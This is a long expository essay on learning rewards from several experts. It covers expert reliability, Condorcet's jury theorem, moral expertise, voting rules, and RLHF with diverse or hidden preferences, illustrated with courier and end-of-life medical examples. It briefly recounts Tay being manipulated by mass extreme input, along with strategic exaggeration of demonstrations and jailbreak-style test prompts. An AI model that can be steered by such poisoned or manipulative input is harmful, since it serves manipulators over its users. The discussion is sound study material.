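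One such assumption is that experts know their environment well. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) infer an expert's reward together with the expert's beliefs about the effects of actions. A setting in their prior, λ (lambda), controls how accurate those beliefs are assumed to be. The method outperformed earlier ones on simulated robots, but Wei and colleagues write that the prior separates high rewards from false optimism only "to some extent". For the courier who fears floods, a high λ would make the error worse, because the learner would attribute his behaviour to a dislike of the canal path rather than to a false belief.

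*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead proposes learning directly how behaviour relates to reward, using tasks with known rewards, which can also reveal α. The firm could pay couriers a fixed bonus for fast practice deliveries on which the canal path is quicker. If the courier still avoided the path, the learner would infer that he does so even when taking it is in his interest. The practice deliveries would help only if the bonus were really what the couriers cared about during them. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model of behaviour and the reward in two separate steps, but according to Skalse and Abate, the attempt ran into significant practical difficulties.

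## Whether experts reveal a shared standard or their own preferences

A learner can identify mistakes only by comparing choices with a standard. A courier firm can measure delivery times and count broken parcels, but in medicine or ethics, people may disagree about the standard itself. The pooled posterior assumes that all experts act on one reward function, but the formula is the same whatever that function describes. It might describe a fact that the experts observe imperfectly, such as which treatment cures patients. It might also describe what the experts personally want, if they happen to want the same thing, or the norms of a job, which they follow at work whether or not they agree with them.

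Doctors who treat dying patients are a good test case because they differ considerably. In *Variability in the pediatric intensivists' threshold for withdrawal/limitation of life support*, 152 of 205 nurses did not believe that all the doctors on their unit had the same threshold for suggesting that a family limit life support. Patients' wishes probably explain little of this kind of variation because, as *What's behind the white coat* points out, hospitals don't usually match intensive care patients to doctors by preference.

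Suppose Dr Osei continues intensive treatment for 73% of her dying patients and Dr Lind for 38% of his, although the patients are similar. Continuing costs a patient 1 in discomfort and gives some chance of recovery. Its Q-value is the chance of recovery multiplied by the value of recovery, minus 1, and the Q-value of stopping is 0. If both doctors have a reliability (α) of 1, at least three explanations fit:

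| Explanation | Dr Osei acts on | Dr Lind acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Dr Osei is too optimistic | A 20% chance of a recovery worth 10 | A 5% chance of a recovery worth 10 |
| They want different things | A 5% chance of a recovery worth 40 to her | A 5% chance of a recovery worth 10 to him |
| Their hospitals have different norms | A 5% chance of a recovery that her hospital treats as worth 40 | A 5% chance of a recovery that his hospital treats as worth 10 |

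In every row, continuing has a Q-value of 1 for Dr Osei and −0.5 for Dr Lind, so all three explanations predict the same behaviour.

### Experts as observers of a fact

If Dr Osei is too optimistic, the two doctors are judging the same fact and she is wrong about it. Evidence suggests that such errors are common. *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences* (Cutler, Skinner and colleagues, 2019) compared regional spending in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, with doctors' and patients' answers to questions about hypothetical cases. Doctors' beliefs about treatment were the most important factor, and patients' demand mattered relatively little. The 2013 version associates 35% of spending on end-of-life care with beliefs that clinical evidence does not support.

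Combining observers should help correct such errors, and the classic argument for doing so is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its assumptions. Each member of a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct. Each has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and is right or wrong independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

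If three doctors are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 65% of the time. With 11 doctors the figure is 75%, and with 101 it is 98%.

The same reasoning shows how strongly the result of a vote supports the winning option. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, considers 100 people who are each right 60% of the time and who vote 55 to 45 for option *a*. Each vote for *a* multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each vote for *b* divides them by 1.5. With an even prior, the ten-vote margin gives pooled posterior odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1.

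When people differ in accuracy, the best weight for a vote is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's probability of being right. Someone who is right 90% of the time should have about 5.4 times the weight of someone who is right 60% of the time. Under the exponential choice rule, this weight equals α when one option is better than the other by 1. The weights on Ana's and Ben's route choices were therefore the ones that voting theorists recommend.

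The theorem's conclusion that large groups are almost always right depends on their members judging independently, which doctors don't do if they all rely on the same misleading scan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later version of the theorem, by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, in which a group's accuracy approaches the probability that the shared circumstances favour the right answer, plus half the probability that they favour neither answer. If the shared evidence misleads doctors in 10% of cases and points them to the right answer in the other 90%, the group's accuracy approaches 90% as more doctors are added.

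Both versions assume there is a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. The chance of recovery has such an answer. But whether a 5% chance justifies further treatment also depends on how much recovery is worth, and it is much less obvious that this has one.

### Votes as estimates or as wishes

In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) contrast two long-standing views of voting. In the first, voters have their own preferences, and an election is a way to reach a compromise. In the second, some candidates really are better than others, and votes are noisy estimates of how good they are. Conitzer and Sandholm take the second view and ask which voting rules always choose the outcome that makes the votes most probable, given some model of voters' errors.

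With three candidates, the Borda rule gives 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each third. Suppose voters put the best candidate first, second or third with probabilities in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, or 57%, 29% and 14%. Each extra point a vote gives a candidate then doubles the probability of that vote if that candidate is the best, so the candidate with the most points is most likely to be the best.

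The Bucklin rule counts each candidate's first places, then top-two places, then top-three places, and elects the first candidate to appear on more than half of the ballots. It can choose the same winner in each of two groups but a different winner when the groups vote together. No estimate based on independent votes with the same pattern of errors can do this, so the Bucklin rule does not correspond to any such pattern.

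However, this test works only because Conitzer and Sandholm restrict the errors. They prove that every voting rule is a maximum likelihood estimator if votes can depend on one another in any way. The proof assigns zero probability to every set of votes where the rule would give the wrong answer. Anyone with enough freedom to choose the error model can therefore present a compromise between preferences as an estimate of the truth.

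Young gives an example in which the same method can be used to estimate a true order or to find a compromise between different values. Sixty voters compare three policies for reducing crime: more police, longer sentences and training for former prisoners. Police beat sentences by 33 to 27, sentences beat training by 42 to 18, and training beats police by 35 to 25, so each policy loses to another. Suppose the policies have a true order of effectiveness and every comparison has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The most probable order is then sentences, training, police, because it agrees with the most comparisons, 104 of 180. If the voters disagree about values instead, the same order is a reasonable compromise, because it contradicts the fewest comparisons, 76. The mathematician John Kemeny had proposed this kind of compromise in 1959.

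If votes are estimates of a correct order, a new voter provides more evidence about that order. A new voter is instead another person to satisfy if votes are wishes, and the best compromise can change because the group has changed. Weighting votes by accuracy makes sense only if a correct order exists.

### Personal wishes and the norms of a role

Some of the variation between doctors' decisions seems to come from their values. Block and Nordenskjöld Syrous (2020), in *Physician-related variability in end-of-life decisions*, interviewed 19 specialists from five Swedish intensive care units. The specialists reported that an outcome one doctor found acceptable might be unacceptable to another, and most were well aware that their own values might affect their decisions. The study is small and relies on what doctors say about themselves and their colleagues, but it counts against assuming that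 they all act on the same reward.

Doctors' decisions at work may also differ from what they would want for themselves. In the survey *How do intensive care physicians wish to die?*, 88.5% of 296 doctors said they would refuse resuscitation if they had an incurable terminal illness, and 75.7% said they would refuse long-term ventilation. A doctor with these views may still resuscitate a patient who wants it. A learner that treated this as evidence of the doctor's own wishes would wrongly infer that the doctor would want resuscitation.

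The survey doesn't establish how doctors behave when they are dying, because only 29% of those invited took part and the illness was hypothetical. According to *End-of-Life Care Received by Physicians Compared With Nonphysicians*, 2,507 doctors who died in Ontario had used both intensive and palliative care more than other people.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) applies the distinction between roles and wishes to people who compare the outputs of language models. They are asked whether an output is helpful, harmless or truthful, so the paper argues that their comparisons are evidence about those criteria. Developers often describe a reward function trained on these comparisons as capturing the preferences of the people who made them, but the paper argues that the method does not recover a "true reward function" in anyone's head.

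On this view, a reward function inferred from doctors describes what their role requires in the situations where the learner observed them. According to the paper, such rewards are likely to be reasonable guides within their context but to generalise poorly outside it. A hospital would therefore have little reason to use a reward inferred in intensive care to decide how to divide its budget between departments.

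The paper also warns that assigning each outcome a single number assumes people can always compare the values at stake. Suppose Dr Lind is torn between a treatment that prolongs a patient's life and one that relieves more pain, and chooses each half the time. Under the exponential rule, the two must have equal Q-values. An improvement that adds 1 to either treatment's Q-value should then raise his chance of choosing that treatment to 73%. If he still chooses each half the time, he may regard the options as incomparable, which no set of Q-values can represent.

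### What "reliable" means

The learner estimates α in the same way under all three interpretations, but the number means something different in each:

| What the reward describes | What a reliable doctor does | What it means if Dr Osei and Dr Lind differ |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about what benefits patients | Usually gets the answer right | At least one of them is making mistakes |
| Each doctor's own wishes | Acts consistently on those wishes | Neither has to be wrong |
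| The norms of the role | Follows the norms, whatever the doctor's own wishes | One of them is breaking a norm, or their norms differ |

Accuracy is a good reason to give one doctor more weight than another, but consistency in acting on one's own wishes is not, because a hesitant doctor's wishes matter as much as a decisive one's. The learner also cannot tell consistency from strength of feeling, since raising α has the same effect on choices as scaling up the reward. With norms, a high α shows that a doctor follows some rule consistently, but the profession might have abandoned that rule ten years ago.

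### Telling error from a difference in values

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from irrationality, and their result also applies to the doctors. Watching Dr Osei treat another thousand similar patients would not show whether she overestimates the chance of recovery or values recovery more highly.

The learner could find out whether Dr Osei is too optimistic by telling her that the true chance of recovery is 5%. If she was too optimistic and now accepts the figure, she will continue treatment for only 38% of patients, but if she already knew it, she will carry on as before. Researchers can also ask doctors about their beliefs directly, as Cutler and colleagues did with hypothetical cases. Neither method is perfect, since Dr Osei might accept the figure in general but not believe it applies to her patients.

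If she does accept the figure and still continues treatment for 73% of them, she and Dr Lind may have different values, or one of the two may be wrong about how much a recovery is worth. More medical data won't settle which, because the answer depends on whether people can be right or wrong about values at all.

### Moral expertise

In the mid-twentieth century, many leading moral philosophers denied that their subject could guide people's actions. Singer (2015) recounts in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* that A. J. Ayer thought moral judgements express attitudes and so cannot be true or false. C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong.

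Singer had challenged this position in *Moral experts* (1972). In *Writings on an Ethical Life*, he says that reaching a moral conclusion involves gathering information, deciding what is relevant and guarding against one's own bias. Someone who has time and is familiar with moral concepts and arguments can therefore be expected to reach a sound conclusion more often than someone with neither.

This claim is about reliability in the jury theorem's sense, but it concerns experts' conclusions, whereas inverse reinforcement learning observes their behaviour. Broad compared learning to act rightly from ethical theory with learning golf from the mathematics of a ball's flight. If he was right, someone could be excellent at moral argument but no better than anyone else at acting well, and a learner that observed their behaviour would gain nothing from their expertise.

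Skill in argument may not produce agreement either. Singer argues that people cannot consistently hold that all human lives have equal worth, whatever their quality, and also allow doctors to turn off the respirator of a patient who has permanently lost consciousness. He accepts that people can resolve the inconsistency by giving up the principle or by condemning the practice, so two doctors could accept his argument and change their behaviour in opposite directions.

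Lohmar mentions two common objections to moral expertise: that moral disagreement is widespread and stable, and that morality may not be objective enough for anyone to be an expert in it. David Archard instead objects that moral theories rest on a common-sense morality which ordinary people already command. *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!* (Gordon, 2014) rejects Archard's argument.

Sarah McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) raises a related problem for moral realists, who believe that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. If such facts exist, some people should know more about them than others, and relying on those people should be as normal as relying on a geographer. Yet it seems odd to accept that eating meat is permissible solely on an expert's word. McGrath suggests that people want to understand why an action is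 right, and that an expert's word alone does not explain this.

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers realists another explanation. The puzzle arises only when the supposed expert has no advantage in factual knowledge, conceptual understanding or freedom from bias. The paper argues that the two people are then equals, and that it is unreasonable to simply replace your own judgement with an equal's. Relying on someone who knows more of the facts is unproblematic, as when a donor asks a friend which charity saves the most lives.

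A patient's family has good reason to trust a doctor's estimate that the chance of recovery is 5%, but much less reason to defer to the doctor on whether that chance is worth the discomfort of treatment. A reward function inferred from doctors' choices can mix the two judgements, and it leaves out the doctors' reasons, which the family might want to examine.

### What realists and anti-realists can make of a shared reward

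A moral realist can interpret the shared reward as an estimate of the moral facts, if the experts are right more often than not. Their agreement is then evidence of the truth, as long as they reached their values independently.

Someone who agrees with Ayer can still use the pooled posterior to summarise attitudes that the experts share, but would have no reason to call Dr Osei unreliable for valuing recovery more than her colleagues do. On this view, the centre of the group, which IRLEED treats as the true reward, would represent a typical attitude.

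Constructivists, who think that moral truths follow from people's practical commitments, can accept or reject a shared standard. If those commitments differ from person to person, the correct reward may differ too, and the learner then needs a separate reward for each expert. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard instead derives morality from commitments that she thinks every agent must have, which allows a single standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a social norm can also serve as the correct answer in a jury theorem, as long as it exists before the group decides. Doctors' choices could then be fallible evidence of their profession's norms, whether or not those norms have any deeper justification.

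Watching more doctors would not help to choose between these positions, because they can all accept the same description of what doctors do.

### Who selects the experts

Someone has to choose the experts before the learner can observe them. If the aim is to discover a fact, it makes sense to choose accurate people, and adding less accurate ones can reduce accuracy. If a doctor who is right 90% of the time joins a simple majority vote with two independent colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time. With optimal weights, the best doctor would always outvote the other two, and accuracy would stay at 90%.

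Setting those weights requires knowing which experts are accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that indicators such as a university education can be misleading. It also reports David Estlund's argument that people can reasonably object to being ruled by others when nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who is more competent. A hospital that records only its senior consultants should therefore be able to show that seniority is correlated with accuracy, and not only with a particular set of values.

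If the reward is meant to represent people's wishes, the choice of experts determines whose wishes count. Observing every doctor would still reveal only what doctors want, or what their role requires. If the reward is meant to describe professional norms, experienced practitioners are the obvious people to observe, but patients may object to those norms.

### People who never demonstrate anything

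Patients have the most at stake in these decisions, but an unconscious patient makes no choices for a learner to observe. The patient's wishes affect the inferred reward only through what doctors believe those wishes are and how much weight they give them, and doctors can be wrong. *Truth Telling and Treatment Strategies in End-of-Life Care* reports a national survey in Taiwan in which nearly 90% of cancer patients favoured supportive care at the end of life. Only 15.8% of their doctors believed that their patients wanted this, and about a third of the doctors thought that patients favoured life-prolonging treatment.

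*End-of-life care preferences of the general public and recommendations of healthcare providers* describes a survey in Japan that found the opposite gap. For a hypothetical patient with advanced cancer, the public wanted more aggressive treatment than healthcare providers recommended. A learner therefore can't correct for missing patient preferences by always adjusting the reward inferred from doctors in the same direction.

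Doctors' decisions may represent some patients worse than others. Several of the Swedish specialists thought that marginalised patients, especially drug users, were at risk of having life-sustaining treatment limited. If doctors do limit treatment earlier for these patients, a learner that can identify them will infer that their recovery is worth less. To find out what the patients want, the hospital has to ask them while they can still answer, or ask people who know them well.

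## How the combined reward settles disagreements between experts

A learner that has inferred what each expert wants may still have to choose one action for all of them. Suppose the courier firm buys a single delivery robot that hands parcels to the couriers along the way, so its route matters to everyone. Cara prefers the canal path, Eva prefers the main road, and both find the side street acceptable:

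| Option | Value to Cara | Value to Eva | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: canal path | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B: main road | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C: side street | 6 | 6 | 12 |

If the robot gives both rewards equal weight, it takes the side street. If Eva's rewards were ten times smaller and her reliability (α) ten times larger, she would behave exactly as before, so we can't tell from recordings which version is right. But the summed rewards would become 10, 1 and 6.6, and the robot would take the canal path.

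### Why the learner averages rewards

The reason for averaging is the theorem by Ramachandran and Amir that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward has the lowest expected loss. The proof depends on the value of a fixed policy π being a weighted sum of the rewards:

V(π, R) = Σ w(s) R(s)

Here w(s) is the expected number of visits to state s, with later visits discounted. It depends on the policy π and the environment but not on the reward. The expected value of π over the posterior is therefore Σ w(s) E[R(s)], which is the value of π under the mean reward. So the optimal policy for the mean reward has the highest expected value. The loss from following π is the value of the best policy for R minus the value of π. The first term doesn't depend on π, so this policy also has the lowest expected loss.

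Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for a family of ways to combine the losses from different starting states, but their argument works only if the learner adds the losses. If the learner instead uses the largest loss, it can sometimes do better with a policy that concentrates its losses on one candidate reward.

Suppose the learner thinks that either Cara's numbers or Eva's are the true reward, and gives Cara's a probability of p. The mean rewards of the three routes are then 10p, 10(1 − p) and 6, so the side street is best if p is between 0.4 and 0.6. Choosing the side street is a sensible hedge if only one of the two rewards is real. But if both are real, there is nothing to hedge against, and p is just the weight given to Cara's reward.

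### Influence through data and reliability

The pooled posterior, which assumes that everyone acts on the same reward, sets this share from behaviour. Suppose the learner considers only these two rewards and finds them equally likely at first. Each trip along the canal path then shifts the log-odds by 10α towards Cara's reward, each trip along the main road shifts them by 10α towards Eva's, and trips along the side street have no effect. If each courier acts on her own reward, the typical results are:

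| Recordings of Cara | Recordings of Eva | Probability of Cara's reward | Robot's route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days, α = 0.1 | 10 days, α = 0.1 | 0.5 | Depends on chance |
| 20 days, α = 0.1 | 10 days, α = 0.1 | 0.96 | Canal path |
| 10 days, α = 0.1 | 10 days, α = 0.2 | 0.0004 | Main road |

Even with equal recordings, the robot rarely takes the side street. A single extra trip along the canal path moves the probability to 0.73, which makes the canal path best. The side street is best only if the 20 recorded trips include as many along the canal path as along the main road, which happens about 12% of the time.

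Being recorded more often or acting more reliably does not entitle an expert to more influence when the experts want different things. The firm may have twice as many recordings of Cara because she works full time, and Eva may have a higher α because she is less easily distracted.

Considering more candidate rewards doesn't raise the side street's rank either. Given unlimited recordings, split equally between the two couriers, the learner settles on a reward that reproduces their average choices. If both couriers have α = 1, each takes the side street on only 2% of days, so the learner ranks it last. The pooled reward ranks routes by how often the couriers choose them overall, much like an election in which people vote only for their favourite.

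Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study this problem in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, where a robot acts for several people with different rewards. They prove that if people always choose their favourite option, a robot that watches for a while and then commits to one option can keep losing value for as long as it operates. They propose letting people control the robot, but having it carry out each person's choice only the first time they make it. After Cara chooses the canal path, she has a reason to choose the side street next, which reveals her second preference.

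### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The best-known argument for adding up people's rewards is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* explains, it assumes that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so that a utility function can represent them. It assumes the same of the machine that acts for them. It also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs, and that the machine prefers one option to another whenever everyone else does. The machine's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

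U(x) = w1 U1(x) + … + wn Un(x)

The posterior mean reward has the same form as Harsanyi's weighted sum, but its weights are probabilities that change with every recording, while his are fixed. His theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. He argued separately for equal weights, reasoning that someone who didn't know which person they would turn out to be should consider each equally likely.

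Equal weights mean little until Cara's and Eva's rewards are measured in the same unit, and their behaviour doesn't determine one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that comparing utilities between people requires a moral justification that utility theory can't provide. It is easy to judge that one person's severe illness matters more than another's discomfort from wearing a mask, but harder to judge how much a courier's favourite route matters to her.

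A common solution is to rescale everyone's rewards to the same total, as Fickinger and colleagues do in part of their analysis. This would undo the division of Eva's numbers by ten, but it would also give someone who hardly cares about the routes as much weight as someone who cares a lot. The result also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the firm adds a service road beside the main road, worth 0 to Cara and 9 to Eva. Eva's total rises from 16 to 25, so each of her other values becomes a smaller share. The canal path now scores 0.625 and the side street 0.615, so adding the service road makes the robot take the canal path.

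### Other rules for the same rewards

The maximin rule chooses the option that is best for whoever does worst. Nash welfare multiplies the values together, which also favours balanced outcomes. The Borda rule uses only the order in which each person ranks the options. The table applies all of these to the original three routes:

| Rule | Original numbers | Eva's numbers divided by ten | Ten added to each of Eva's numbers |
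|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Side street | Canal path | Side street |
| Maximin | Side street | Side street | Canal path |
| Nash welfare | Side street | Side street | Canal path |
| Borda | Three-way tie | Three-way tie | Three-way tie |

The sum requires a common unit, while maximin and Nash welfare depend on where each person's zero is. Adding ten to all of Eva's numbers would not change her choices here, so behaviour doesn't determine the zero either. The Borda rule needs neither a common unit nor a zero, but it ignores how good the side street is, so it would still produce a tie if the side street were worth only 1 to each courier.

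The choice of rule also affects how much of the posterior the learner has to keep. The mean reward for each expert is enough for a sum, but maximin requires the whole posterior because the average of the lowest reward generally differs from the lowest of the average rewards.

### Experts who also disagree about facts

Suppose a firm is offered a contract that will bring work either to the canal side of town or to the main-road side. Cara is 90% sure the work will come to the canal side, and Eva is 90% sure it will come to the main-road side. Cara would gain 1 from work on the canal side and lose 2 from work on the main-road side, and the reverse is true for Eva. Each expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, so both want the firm to sign. But if the firm averages their beliefs and their values separately, it gives each side a 50% chance and values either outcome at −0.5, so it turns the contract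 down.

The economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that this problem is general. Under mild conditions, a group that combines its members' beliefs separately from their values can't always respect their unanimous preferences unless one member dictates the result. But perhaps a group shouldn't always respect such agreement. Cara and Eva agree only because they make opposite predictions, and it might be wiser to have them compare their evidence first.

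In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) assume that the people involved have already done this and still disagree. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No fixed weights produce this policy. If neither person has more than twice the other's weight, the robot always splits the cake. Otherwise, it always gives the whole cake to the person with more weight.

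A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for the other. Critch and Russell prove that to follow such a policy, the robot must evaluate each person's interests using that person's own beliefs, and multiply each person's initial weight by the probability they gave to what the robot has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) describes this change in weights as settling a bet between the owners. When everyone has the same beliefs, the weights don't change, and the result is Harsanyi's sum.

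The weights are calculated as in Bayes' rule, so they can become extremely unequal. If the robot divided five cakes and all were red, Alice's weight would be 59,049 times Bob's. Bob's wishes would hardly count because he was wrong about the colour of cakes. He accepted this risk when he agreed to the policy, but a courier has made no such agreement when the firm records their deliveries.

### Strategic demonstrations

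Experts who know that a robot will learn from them have a reason to exaggerate in their demonstrations. A second paper by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, shows how to do this when the robot uses maximum entropy inference, which reproduces the average feature totals of the demonstrations. Suppose Cara's deliveries score 2 on parcel safety, and Eva wants the robot to score 6. If Eva also scores 6 in her deliveries, the robot will score 4. If she is careful enough to score 2 × 6 − 2 = 10, the robot will score 6. In larger problems a computer can work out the best exaggeration quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation won't prevent experts from exaggerating.

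A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard rules out a general solution. Any method that never gives anyone a reason to misrepresent their preferences must be a random mixture of rules that allow only two possible outcomes and rules that let one person choose from a menu.

Fickinger and colleagues cite the real case of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. In less than 24 hours, pranksters trained it to make racist comments by sending it a very large number of very extreme messages. The pooled posterior is also vulnerable to large amounts of input.

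Experts have less reason to exaggerate when their demonstrations have real consequences for them. Cara loses at least 4 if she takes a route other than the canal path on her own deliveries, and she can gain at most 10 by misleading the robot. If she cares more than 2.5 times as much about her own deliveries as about the robot's, lying can't benefit her. Fickinger and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their example of three people voting on three options, the share of possible preferences for which lying can benefit a voter falls from a third to a ninth when the consequences of casting a vote matter as much as the outcome.

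Recordings of ordinary work therefore give better evidence than demonstrations staged for the robot. But a robot that learns from a week of recordings may go on to make thousands of trips, so the couriers may care much more about how it behaves than about how their own work goes that week.

### Hidden differences and the Borda count

Developers of chatbots face the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare pairs of answers and the developer fits a single reward to all the comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects these comparisons but is missing from the model's input, such as the identity of the person making the comparison. They prove that if the learner ignores hidden context, the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda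 count, which is the average probability that an answer wins against the others.

In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof that, with unlimited data and a reward that can take any value for each answer, the answer that wins more often must have the higher reward. This is because the fit is best when each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual one, and the predicted win rate rises with the answer's reward in the same way for every answer.

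Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each loses 1 unit of utility from seeing the information, while each of the others gains 10. Showing the information benefits users by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 on average, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to omit it.

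The Borda count ranks answers in the same order as average utility when people's differences act like random noise with the same distribution for every answer. But no method can always recover that order from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving full weight to strong preferences isn't always desirable, because it could let the people with the most extreme views decide.

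Their method estimates a distribution of values for each answer instead of a single number, so a wide distribution can reveal disagreement. They tested it on comparisons in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The standard model preferred the harmful answer for 25% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. A version of the new method that judged answers by the low end of their distributions did so for 13%. On ordinary prompts, this version judged helpfulness correctly 66% of the time, against 68% for the standard model.

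This helps detect a disagreement but doesn't resolve it. Choosing the low end is itself a rule, and it favours answers nobody strongly dislikes.

### The case for choosing the rule openly

Fitting one reward to many people already applies some voting rule, so in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should choose the rule deliberately. Developers can use social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, to learn what each rule does. In one of the paper's examples, 23 people rank three options, x, y and z. Four rank them xyz, four xzy, nine yzx, four zxy and two zyx.

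| Rule | Calculation | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | z gets 25 points, y gets 24 and x gets 20 | z |
| Instant runoff | z has the fewest first places and drops out, then x beats y by 12 to 11 | x |
| Ranked pairs | x beats y 12–11, y beats z 13–10 and z beats x 15–8; the rule ignores the narrowest of these results | y |

The same preferences can therefore make any of the three options the winner.

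A developer might want a rule to be anonymous, which in social choice theory means that swapping two people's ballots never changes the result. Weighting experts by α violates anonymity. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether that is acceptable in AI development, where some evaluators may be more experienced than others. A developer might also want a rule that removes the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose two people rate an answer 6 and a third thinks it deserves 3. By rating it 0, the third person can lower the average from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6.

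*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* raises objections to any voting rule that counts everyone's answers equally. People's answers might describe what they would enjoy, what they think is right, or whether a response meets a given criterion, and a rule that suits one of these may not suit another. Even if most users would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, it may be right to give the copyright holders a veto. When people disagree about what is harmful, it may be better to rely on those the harm affects most, partly because they know more about it. Conitzer and colleagues treat the choice of who gives feedback as an open question.

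Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig, cited in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), point out that an election has a short list of candidates, while a language model can produce a vast range of answers and changes as developers collect more data. The learner therefore also has to generalise from a few comparisons, which can break guarantees that a voting rule would otherwise provide. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2024 proof that when rewards are weighted sums of features, as in most of the courier examples, the best-fitting weights can rank one answer above another even if everyone prefers the second.

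### Recent results on diverse feedback

Halpern and colleagues also study how much value a method can lose by relying on comparisons. They divide the highest average value that any policy could achieve by the value the method achieves, in the worst case consistent with the comparisons. When α is large, this ratio can be at least about α for RLHF. Nash learning, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in more than half of comparisons, keeps the ratio to about α/2. No method can guarantee a lower ratio if each person makes only one comparison. Both ratios grow with α because people's choices become more consistent and so reveal less about how strongly they feel.

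More information from each person can help more than a better rule for combining their preferences. If comparisons split evenly between two answers, everyone may be indifferent or there may be two opposing camps, and one comparison per person can't distinguish these cases. Two comparisons from each person can, under certain conditions, reveal how preferences vary across the population, and the developer can then apply any rule. A firm loses this kind of information if it pools its couriers' recordings anonymously instead of labelling each one with the courier's name.

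In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) start from separate estimates of each person's preferences and assume that utilities are weighted sums of known features. They summarise a model's behaviour by the average amount of each feature it delivers, compared with choosing at random. Each person's welfare is then a weighted sum of these amounts, so maximising total welfare is a linear problem, and developers can add other requirements as constraints.

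Random dictatorship picks a person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody can gain by lying, because a person's report matters only when the rule picks them. But the rule can leave everyone worse off than another option would. If the robot follows Cara half the time and Eva half the time, each expects a value of 5, while the side street would give both of them 6.

Another option is to maximise total welfare subject to a limit on how much any person or group may lose, with maximin as a special case. Suppose Eva's numbers really are a tenth as large as Cara's, so that the sum favours the canal path. If the firm requires each courier to get at least half the value of her favourite route, only the side street qualifies, with 6 out of 10 for Cara and 0.6 out of 1 for Eva. This requirement depends on where the zero of each courier's numbers is set, but not on their unit. Someone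 at the firm also has to choose the limit of a half.
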